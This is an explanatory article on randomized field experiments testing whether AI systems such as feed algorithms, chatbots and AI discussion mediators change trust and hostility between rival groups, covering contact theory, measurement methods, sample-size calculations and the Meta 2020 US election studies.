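# Field experiments on how AI affects trust between groups

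## What these experiments try to measure

Field experiments on AI and trust between groups are randomized studies of whether AI systems make members of rival groups more or less willing to rely on one another. The groups may be political parties, religions, castes or ethnic communities. Social scientists call a person's own group the ingroup and the group that person sees as the other side the outgroup. In a field experiment, people encounter the treatment where they normally would, such as in their own social media feed or through the assistant on their phone. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to complete a set task inside a questionnaire, such as one chat with a bot.

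AI can affect trust between two groups in three ways. It can rank what they see of each other. If a feed algorithm puts a furious Republican's post at the top of a Democrat's screen every morning, the Democrat may come to think that most Republicans are furious. It can talk with one side alone, as when a voter asks an assistant why anyone would support the other party. It can also take part in conversations between the two groups. *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that put 128 Afghans into online discussion groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. In 24 of the 32 groups, a chatbot encouraged discussion, for instance by asking what the merits of a proposal were.

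### Trust, warmth and prejudice

Trust between groups is the willingness to depend on members of another group when they could exploit that dependence. Examples include lending money to a stranger of another religion and accepting a vote count from an official of the other party. Generalized social trust is the broader belief that one can trust most people, whatever their group.

Many studies in this field measure something other than trust, usually affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers typically ask people to rate both sides on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract the other side's rating from their own side's. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 scores 60. If a scandal then lowers their rating of their own party to 60, the score drops to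 40, even though they like the other party no better and have no new reason to trust it.

Prejudice is a negative view of people because of the group they belong to. It usually goes along with distrust, but a person can have one without the other. What people report can also differ from what they do. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) describes a 12-week support programme that placed Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed or separate classes. Two weeks after it ended, those from the mixed classes held less prejudiced attitudes than those from the separate classes, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture.

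Disagreement on policy is also different from distrust between groups. Two people can disagree about taxes for decades and still trust each other. A chatbot that talks someone out of a position on immigration may or may not change how that person sees people on the other side of the issue. Trust in AI is a separate matter too, because a user may rely entirely on an assistant's account of the other party while trusting that party's supporters less than before.

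### The contact hypothesis

The best-known theory of how relations between groups improve is the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. Drawing on American studies of desegregated housing and workplaces, Allport expected contact to reduce prejudice when four conditions held: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. He warned that without these conditions, more contact would bring more trouble.

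*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies from the half century that followed, covering some 250,000 people in 38 countries. More contact was associated with less prejudice, with an average correlation of about −0.21 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). The correlation was stronger, at −0.29, for programmes built around Allport's conditions, but it still averaged −0.20 in the remaining samples, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential. They also found nearly the same effect on attitudes toward the whole outgroup as toward the particular people met.

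The correlation between contact and prejudice could arise because tolerant people seek out contact and prejudiced people avoid it. Pettigrew and Tropp countered that the correlation was stronger, at −0.28, in studies whose participants had no choice about the contact, and stronger still in true experiments. They were less able to rule out the possibility that studies with weak results go unpublished. Most of their checks found little sign of this, but when one corrected for missing small studies, the overall relationship was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

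Only 5% of those studies had assigned contact at random. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore kept only randomized studies that measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began, and found 27. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviation (SD) units, and 24 of 27 comparisons showed a reduction. An effect in SD units is the effect divided by the spread of the outcome, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Larger studies found smaller effects, and when they extrapolated this trend to a study of infinite size, the predicted effect was about zero, with a wide margin of error. The three studies that had published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result, found an average effect of 0.016 SD units. No study of racial or ethnic contact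 had included anyone over 25.

Three studies are weak grounds for rejecting a whole literature, and newer work finds a somewhat larger average effect. Lowe tracked down the results of 41 pre-registered contact experiments with 39,623 participants and counted only the main outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand. The average effect was 0.08 SD, equivalent to moving a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 61 papers on in-person contact, registered or not, and found an average effect of 0.29 SD. He translates this into about one extra token out of ten in a trust game, where a player decides how much to hand to someone who may keep it all. Among registered studies alone, his average was 0.15 SD. The two reviews' averages differ partly because Lowe and Clochard counted different outcomes.

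Contact probably does reduce prejudice a little, though the early averages were too high. It is still unclear how far the benefit extends to outgroup members whom participants have not met. Lowe found that, within the same experiments, effects on attitudes and behaviour toward the outgroup in general were 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. In one of these experiments, Iraqi Christians who had played football on mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but not detectably more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest, although experiments that varied a single condition, such as a common goal, tended to find that it helped.

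The theory fits AI only loosely. Pettigrew and Tropp counted only face-to-face interaction between members of the groups as contact. A feed can show people the outgroup without any interaction, and such exposure can increase prejudice. Paluck, Green and Green cite an experiment in which prejudice rose among non-Hispanic commuters after Spanish speakers began appearing at their train stations. A chatbot is not a member of the outgroup, even when it argues the outgroup's case. An AI mediator comes closest to providing contact because real people from both groups talk to each other, though usually by text.

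Online contact may also have different effects from contact in person. The seven online experiments in Lowe's set had effects about 0.25 SD larger than the in-person ones. He suggests that people may feel less anxious online, that researchers may run online studies more carefully, or that participants may guess the hypothesis and answer to suit it. The last possibility is a concern for the AI studies, most of which run online. A large change in attitudes after ten minutes with a chatbot would also need explaining, because much longer contact in person can have limited effects. In Norway, eight weeks of sharing a room with ethnic minority soldiers improved recruits' views of immigrants' work ethic but did not change whether they thought immigrants made the country a better place to live.

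### Random assignment and two kinds of effect

Suppose that people who follow accounts from the other party turn out to be less hostile to it. Following those accounts may have reduced their hostility, or they may have been less hostile to begin with. Researchers can compare people of the same age, education and party, but they cannot measure everything that might matter, and Gerber and Green (2012) point out in *Field Experiments* that nobody can be sure what all those factors are. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, every trait, measured or not, will on average be equally common in both groups. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the treatment or from chance.

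Chance can still have a large effect in a small study. In the Afghan experiment, prejudice on a seven-point scale of social distance fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in the groups with the chatbot and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in the groups without it. About two-thirds of the difference between those changes came from the rise among the 32 people in the control groups, and some of that rise may only be an unusually low starting score moving back toward normal.

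The simplest result of a randomized study is the assignment effect, also known as the intention-to-treat effect:

*Assignment effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to treatment − average outcome of everyone assigned to control*

It includes people who never opened the app. That makes it the right figure for a company or a government deciding whether to offer something, since some of the public will ignore the offer too. It does not give the effect of the treatment on those who actually took it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the original problem, because people who bother to use a tool differ from people who don't. The standard solution is to scale up the assignment effect:

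*Effect among the exposed = assignment effect ÷ (share exposed in the treatment group − share exposed in the control group)*

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of political scientists, gives an example in which the average outcome is 50 in the treatment group and 10 in the control group, so the assignment effect is 40. If 80% of the treatment group and nobody in the control group took the treatment, the effect among the exposed is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. If 90% of the treatment group took it and 10% of the control group obtained it on their own, the difference in exposure is still 0.8, so the result is still 50.

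The result of the division is valid only if several assumptions hold. Assignment must be random, and it must change how many people are exposed. It must also affect the outcome only through exposure. A browser extension that reorders a feed would violate this assumption if it also made the site so slow that people stopped using it, or if installing it told them that the study was about political hostility. No one can do the opposite of what they are assigned, such as using the chatbot only if told not to. Finally, one person's assignment must not affect another person's outcome. This is hard to ensure on a social network, where a calmer user may write calmer posts that people in the control group then read.

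Even when all this holds, the result describes only compliers, the people whose exposure depended on their assignment, who may be as few as 6% of the sample. Dividing by the share of compliers also adds no evidence, because the margin of error grows in roughly the same proportion as the effect, and an assignment effect of zero stays zero. The method also works badly when people are only partly exposed. Someone assigned to use an assistant for a month may use it twice, and EGAP warns that the usual calculation is biased in such cases. Researchers can avoid the division by giving the control group a placebo, such as a chatbot that discusses cooking, and comparing the people who used each bot, provided that the topic does not influence who shows up.

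### Four tests of a field experiment

Randomization tells researchers that the treatment caused the difference. It does not tell them whether the same thing would happen outside the study. Coppock and Green (2015) list four respects in which laboratory and field studies typically differ, while conceding that the line between them is sometimes blurry. Turned into questions, they make a usable set of tests:

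- Who takes part? Ideally, the people who would ordinarily encounter the treatment.
- What is the treatment? A real product or policy, or something close to one.
- Where do people meet it? In their own feed, team or workplace, and not in a questionnaire.
- How do researchers measure the outcome? By what people do in the normal course of life, and preferably not by a survey that reminds them of the study.

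The Iraqi football experiment does well on all four. Players joined real teams, and the researcher looked at whom they trained with six months later. Sahab and colleagues describe their Afghan study as an online experiment, and it does much worse. The ethnic divisions were real, but little else about the situation was ordinary. They recruited through an agency's job portal, selected English speakers aged 23 to 37 with university degrees, paid them $30, gave them a topic to discuss on a specialized platform and measured the results by questionnaire.

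Many studies called "field experiments" meet only some of the criteria. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to the platforms, which rarely let outsiders change how their systems work. Researchers can use a browser extension to rerank posts in people's own feeds, but only for people willing to install it. When Meta cooperated with independent scholars around the 2020 US election, the scholars could vary the feeds of real Facebook and Instagram users, but they still needed a survey to measure how those users felt about the other party.

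Studies most often fall short in how they measure outcomes, and the choice of measure can change the result. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that the effects of contact between groups were almost a tenth of a standard deviation smaller when something was at stake, such as real money or observed behaviour, than when people reported their views. That gap is about as large as the average effect of contact in his review.

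## How trust and hostility between groups are measured

Studies of how AI affects relations between groups use a small set of measures. Most are survey questions about feelings, and a few record what people do with their money or time. An AI system can improve relations between two groups on one measure without changing them on another.

### Feeling thermometers

American political scientists have used feeling thermometers since the 1970s to track hostility between the parties. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, interviewers read out a name and ask respondents to rate it on the thermometer, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. After the 2024 election, Democrats rated Democrats 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated them 30.3, according to the *Election 2024 Report* from the Polarization Research Lab, a group of political scientists.

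The question takes seconds to answer, and researchers can compare new results with decades of old ones. Its main weakness is that the word "Republicans" can bring to mind either politicians or ordinary voters. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship?* (2018), Druckman and Levendusky found that people answering questions about the other party think of its politicians more than its voters, and that they dislike the politicians more.

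A treatment can therefore raise the rating without making anyone's feelings warmer. Suppose a Democrat feels 10 degrees toward Republican politicians and 40 toward Republican voters, and answers with a weighted average of the two. If politicians have 70% of the weight, the answer is 19. Chatting with a bot that speaks as an ordinary Republican voter might reduce the politicians' weight to 40%, which would raise the answer to 28. This 9-degree rise would be large for this field, even though the Democrat likes both groups only as much as before. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about politicians and voters separately.

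The mix of respondents and the other questions in a survey can also affect how much hostility it measures. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023) considers four ways in which the election survey might overstate hostility, including too many strong partisans in the sample and the priming effect of political questions. An experiment with a political chatbot could have both problems, since it may attract people who care a lot about politics, and a ten-minute conversation may remind them of what divides the parties.

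### Social distance, traits and anxiety

In 1925 the sociologist Emory Bogardus published a scale based on relationships instead of feelings. Sahab and colleagues used it in their Afghan experiment. They asked participants for the closest relationship they would accept with someone from the other ethnic group in their discussion:

1. marriage
2. close friend
3. neighbour
4. co-worker
5. citizen of my country
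6. visitor to my country
7. exclusion from my country

The scale is cumulative, so anyone who would accept a member of the other group as a neighbour should also accept one as a co-worker. Average scores are hard to interpret because the steps are unequal but scored the same. Moving from "exclusion" to "visitor" counts for as much as moving from "neighbour" to "close friend". Someone may also rule out marriage for religious reasons while trusting the other group completely.

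Studies of political parties usually ask a simpler question, such as how comfortable people would be with close friends from the other party. The answers can differ sharply from thermometer ratings. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 32,059 American partisans that put several measures on scales from 0 to 100. In the control group, hostility toward the other party averaged 68.1, but the wish to keep a distance from its supporters averaged only 30.7. Many Americans who dislike the other party would still be friends with its voters. Druckman and Levendusky likewise concluded that most of the usual questions capture affective polarization, but that questions about social distance do not. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* also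 reports differences between the measures, among 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands. The measures shared underlying factors but differed in their causes and in their links to the supposed consequences of polarization.

Trait ratings are another common measure. Respondents rate how well words such as "honest", "intelligent", "selfish" and "hypocritical" describe the other side. The result depends on which words the researchers choose, and few of the words concern trust. A voter may rate the other party's supporters as intelligent and fear them more for that reason. Some researchers ask respondents directly how much they trust a party to do what is right, but this measures trust in the organisation and its leaders rather than in the people who vote for it.

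Researchers measure intergroup anxiety by asking people to imagine a meeting. Sahab and colleagues had participants picture themselves as the only member of their own group in a discussion, then rate their feelings from 1 to 5 on six pairs of words, such as relaxed and nervous, or open and defensive. The six answers were fairly consistent with one another. (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 before the discussions and 0.90 at the end.)

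Consistent answers can still be wrong. Average anxiety started at 1.34 in the groups with a chatbot and 1.20 in those without, barely above the scale's minimum, even though ethnic violence in Afghanistan was continuing. Either the experiment attracted unusually relaxed people or participants were unwilling to admit their anxiety. The averages had little room to fall. In the chatbot groups the average dropped to 1.17, while in the control groups it was again 1.20 at the end.

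### Social trust and trust games

The standard question about generalized social trust makes people choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". It is one of the few survey questions in this field that mention trust. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reported a small rise in trust on this question after the researchers changed what people saw in their social media feeds. But the question does not mention any group, so researchers cannot tell whom a respondent counts among "most people". A person who lives, works and worships with members of one group may be thinking only of them. A sensible person can also believe that most strangers are honest and still be careful with them, so the two answers are not opposites.

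Economists prefer to watch people take a risk. In the usual version of the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player, the sender, passes on, and the receiver then decides how much to return. The payoffs are:

*Sender's payoff = starting sum − amount sent + amount returned*

*Receiver's payoff = 3 × amount sent − amount returned*

Suppose the sender starts with $10. If the sender keeps it all, the receiver gets nothing. If the sender passes it all on, the experimenter triples it and the receiver holds $30. If the receiver then returns half, both players end with $15, but if the receiver returns nothing, the sender loses the $10. The sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled money. Researchers can tell the sender that the receiver is a Muslim, a Hindu, a Democrat or a Republican, and compare how much people entrust to each group.

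The trust game fits the definition of trust well, but the amount sent also reflects generosity and willingness to take risks. Researchers can partly separate these motives with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. Giving in a dictator game takes no trust, so if people send the outgroup more in the trust game but give it no more in the dictator game, generosity is unlikely to be the reason.

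Voelkel and colleagues used only the dictator game, in which they gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average. The game measures goodwill with real money, but it does not measure trust.

### Questions in the feed and costly choices

Participants drop out of long studies, and they stop answering surveys soonest. Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 survey responses at sign-up, 5,700 in the week before the 2024 US election and 3,739 the following January. They therefore also placed one question a week in participants' social media feeds, drawn at random from a set of five. People can answer these questions in a second, right where they have just seen the posts the researchers changed.

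The method has drawbacks. A single question is a noisier measure than an index of several, and because five questions rotate, each person gets a particular one only about every fifth week. The method also reaches only people who open the feed. If the new ranking makes angry users visit less often, the remaining answers will look calmer even if nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers can test whether people will give something up for what they say they believe by having them make a choice. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a conversation with a real member of the other party and an unpleasant task. Such choices are harder to fake than survey answers, but they also reflect how much people mind what they have to give up. Someone may skip a meeting with the other side because the bus takes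 an hour, rather than out of hostility.

### The football leagues in Iraq

The best model for measuring behaviour is a football experiment in Iraq, which involved no AI. The Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, and its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) set up football leagues for displaced people and invited amateur Christian teams in two cities to join. Forty-two of the roughly 45 teams in the area took part.

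Every team received three extra players for the two-month season. Mousa ranked the teams by how much their players felt they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired similar teams, and randomized within each pair whether the newcomers were Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim and Christian newcomers were equally skilled, and league guidelines gave them about the same playing time. Conditions were close to Allport's ideal because teammates cooperated toward a shared goal and Christian leaders endorsed the leagues. The Islamic State had displaced the Muslim players too, which probably made them easier to accept.

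Mousa then measured behaviour toward two sets of Muslims, first those in and around the league. At the end of the season, players voted for a newcomer on another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Christians from mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to choose a Muslim. They were also 13 points more likely to agree to play on a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some had stayed with their old teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

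To measure behaviour toward strangers, Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away. Each voucher carried the player's identification number, and the manager kept the used ones so Mousa could see who had gone. Players were also invited to a dinner with traditional dancing, where they might meet the Muslim players' families and friends. They could also donate their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation, usually their church, or to one that served both faiths, such as a cancer ward. Mousa found that playing on a mixed team had no detectable effect on any of these choices. Players from mixed teams also did not become more willing to trust a Muslim to receive a cash transfer on their behalf, which was the study's most direct question about trust.

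Attitudes barely changed either. Christians from mixed teams were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christian suffering. The exception was an index of national unity, which rose by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because more players agreed that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary.

The obvious reading is that players learned to trust the Muslims they knew but not Muslims in general. Mousa also notes that voting for a player takes almost no effort, while a trip to Mosul takes time, fuel and courage. This difference cannot explain everything, because weekly training takes a lot of time and showed the largest effect. Each result is based on 183 to 459 players, so the study could also have missed a modest change toward strangers, though it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the change toward peers. In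 an exploratory test, the effect on behaviour was about 30 percentage points larger within the league than outside it.

Mousa named the main outcomes in advance, followed players for months and recorded most of the behaviour without asking anyone how they felt. A study of AI mediators could do the same by checking six months later whether participants still talk to the people they met and whether they also approach strangers from the other group.

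### Why measures disagree

The experiment by Voelkel and colleagues is the broadest test of which measures change together. They asked researchers and activists for ways to reduce partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices or support for partisan violence, and received 252 ideas. They tested 25 in one online survey experiment. These included short videos, articles, a quiz and a chatbot that corrected people's guesses about the two parties' policy views.

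Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility toward the other party. The average reduction was 5.0 points, and the largest, 10.5 points, came from a video of British people who bonded despite their political disagreements. The chatbot reduced hostility by 3.3 points. Two weeks later, the effects the researchers remeasured had shrunk to about a third of their original size.

Every participant answered questions on eight outcomes, so the researchers could also check whether the treatments that reduced hostility most also improved the other outcomes most. A correlation of 1 in the last column would mean that the effects on the two outcomes rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

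| Outcome | Control group average (0–100) | Treatments that reduced it, of 25 | Correlation with effects on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility toward the other party | 68.1 | 23 | – |
| General distrust of people | 53.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Social distance from the other party's supporters | 30.7 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 20.9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 6 | 0.56 |
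| Biased judgement of political facts | 51.6 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | −0.02 |

The correlation of 0.73 is the best evidence that thermometer ratings carry some information about trust. It is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people answered both questions. If chance put a few more good-natured people into one treatment group, that group would show both less hostility and less distrust. The trust question was also about people in general, so even a perfect correlation would not show that Democrats had become more willing to depend on Republicans.

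Effects on hostility poorly predicted effects on democratic attitudes. Scholars and practitioners surveyed by Voelkel and colleagues had expected treatments' effects on hostility to correlate at about 0.5 with their effects on support for both undemocratic practices and violence. One treatment, which described Democrats and Republicans as part of an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict, cut hostility by 10.2 points but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Another, which showed scenes of democratic collapse abroad and of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3 points.

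Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, reached a similar conclusion by using the trust game as a treatment. In four of their five experiments, participants played three rounds as the receiver. Some were paired with senders from the other party who trusted them with much of their money, and others with senders who gave them nothing. The trusting senders made participants feel much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its supporters. But participants didn't become more supportive of democratic norms or judge their own party's representatives differently. Broockman and colleagues estimate that their experiments, which had 12,341 participants in total, reversed the equivalent of three decades of growth in affective polarization. To check that the result didn't depend on the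 game, the fifth experiment instead corrected common misperceptions and had participants do an exercise about a friend from the other party.

The experiments measured only immediate effects, and they were better at reducing hostility than at increasing it, so a rise in hostility might still damage democratic norms. The United States may also be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* (2026) describes a nine-country experiment in which researchers told a third of participants that people across political divides have a lot in common and asked them to list three similarities. Where the exercise worked, ratings shifted by 3 to 10 points, and people became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. It had no detectable effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American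 hostility may be too entrenched for such an exercise to change.

Measures can give different results because they concern different people, differ in what respondents stand to lose, or depend on different beliefs. A Republican who likes Democrats more may still think that they would cheat in an election, and may support cheating first. Results can also differ because of low starting points. Support for violence averaged 10.8 out of 100, so most people had little room to lower their answers. An AI system that raises thermometer ratings has probably made people somewhat more comfortable with the other side, but researchers would need to measure separately whether it has made them more willing to lend money to its members or accept defeat by them.

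### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants answer to suit the hypothesis. It biases an experiment if it is stronger in the treatment group than in the control group, which is likely in chatbot studies. Participants who talk for ten minutes with a polite bot speaking for Republicans and then rate Republicans can work out the study's purpose more easily than control participants who chatted about pets.

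The problem can arise in the field too. Mousa told players that community-building was one of the leagues' aims, so some may have agreed to join a mixed team the next season because it seemed like the right answer. Players are much less likely to have trained with Muslims every week six months later just to be polite.

Measuring gifts of real money offers some protection against answers meant to please researchers. In the megastudy, treatments that raised thermometer ratings more also raised gifts to the other party more, with a correlation of 0.83. This is evidence that the warmer ratings were not merely polite. But the average gift rose by only 2.2 cents, an amount participants could have given just to please the researchers. A better safeguard is to measure the outcome later, in a setting that participants do not connect with the treatment.

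### How many people a study needs

Even a valid measure is useless if the sample is too small. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 1.5 points on a thermometer. That is a realistic target, since Stray and colleagues found a change of about that size in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. The number of people they need in each arm is:

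*Participants per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²*

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With an SD of 20, close to what both Voelkel et al. and Lira Luttges et al. observed, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 2.25, or about 2,790 people per arm. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

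The gap between two ratings is harder to measure precisely than one rating because it contains the noise of both. If each rating has an SD of 20 and the two are uncorrelated, the gap has an SD of about 28, and the required sample size doubles to about 5,580 people per arm.

Asking people the same question before the treatment can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. Adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, which reduces the requirement from 2,790 participants to about 1,000.

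Weak take-up increases the number of participants needed. If only half of the treatment group uses the chatbot, and nobody in the control group does, an effect of 1.5 points among users means that the average effect of being assigned to the chatbot is only 0.75 points. The required sample quadruples, to about 11,160 people per arm without the earlier measurement and about 4,020 with it.

A study needs more participants if it assigns whole teams or discussion groups to conditions, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. If it assigns teams of 11 and a tenth of the variation in answers lies between teams, it needs twice as many people as it would if it assigned each person separately.

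The Afghan experiment had 96 people with a chatbot and 32 without. If each person is measured once and the discussion groups are ignored, the difference between the two arms has to reach about 0.4 SD to be statistically significant. Adjusting for an earlier measurement that correlates at 0.8 with the final one would lower that threshold to about 0.24 SD. The average effect in Lowe's review of contact experiments was 0.08 SD. If the chatbot's true effect were that small, any statistically significant benefit found in the experiment would be at least three times the true effect.

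## Experiments that use a platform's own settings

Feed algorithms are AI systems that choose and order posts, largely by predicting what each person will click, like or share. The simplest way to test whether one makes people more hostile is to change a setting for some users at random. Anyone can change some settings, such as which news outlets they follow, but only the company can change others. For those, researchers need the company's cooperation and have to settle who will hold the data and who will decide what to publish.

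### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 17 outside academics ran the largest experiments of this kind around the US presidential election of November 2020. Meta changed people's feeds and recorded what they saw, and the survey organisation NORC collected their questionnaire answers. The academics describe the terms in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal or privacy reasons or because it was infeasible. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. None of the academics took money from Meta.

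These terms protected the results from Meta's influence better than the choice of questions. The project had appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison to monitor the collaboration. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner called the studies rigorous and ethical but concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

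Meta recruited participants by placing invitations at the top of people's feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people received the invitation and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. These volunteers were unusually heavy users; those in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers divided the volunteers among several experiments, three of which changed the feed from late September to late December.

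In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. They studied more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Affective polarization did not change significantly.

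A companion experiment, Guess and colleagues' *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. The political balance of their feeds hardly changed, since like-minded sources still supplied 51.1% of posts. According to Iyer, the researchers found no detectable effect on many outcomes, including affective polarization, support for political violence, trust in the media and confidence in political institutions.

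The third experiment, with 23,377 participants, tested the popular idea that people grow hostile because they hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Meta push down all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that shared a participant's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of posts in the treatment group and 53.7% in the control group, or 92 posts on a typical day instead of 143.

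Sources from the other side filled less than half of the gap left by the reduction in like-minded posts. Their share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, while the share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants also counteracted the treatment to some extent, since they were more likely than the control group to react to a like-minded post when they saw one.

Nyhan and colleagues named eight main attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, and none changed significantly. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and for these the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction. The eighth, for how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, was 0.056 SD (interval 0.001 to 0.111). The treatment also had no significant effect in any of the planned subgroups, such as people with extreme views or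 people whose feeds were very one-sided at the start.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these changes had altered the control condition of the chronological-feed experiment while it was running, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly tested an emergency version.

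Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to track views of news from over a thousand outlets. After election day, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%, and it stayed low until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests the emergency measures might explain part of that difference. The algorithmic feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures had cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still 22% fewer than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer.

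The true figure could be higher or lower. The drop in untrustworthy news began on election day, when the experiment was almost half over, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. But false claims probably surged after the vote, and if so, 24% understates the measures' effect.

*Science*, which published the original article, printed a reply from Guess and colleagues along with an editorial. The original article had already acknowledged that another ranking system might have produced different results. The two sides disagree more about disclosure. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor, Holden Thorp, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta told Thorp that it had been open about them.

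The dispute affects the findings on hostility between the parties mainly in the chronological-feed experiment. If the emergency measures made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the comparison may understate how much the ordinary algorithm divides people. Bagchi and colleagues measured the reliability of news, not hostility, so they have no evidence that it does. The problem is smaller for the other two experiments because their treatment groups kept the algorithm, so the emergency measures presumably affected both the treatment and control groups.

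The dispute also shows a weakness in pre-registration. It does not bind platforms, which do not have to announce changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its algorithm while the study runs.

### Offering people news from the other side

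The economist Ro'ee Levy had already run a large experiment on Facebook without the company's help, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021). In early 2018, Levy recruited American users and randomly offered them subscriptions to conservative outlets, liberal outlets or none. Participants subscribed by liking an outlet's Facebook page, as users do every day. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlet's posts they saw.

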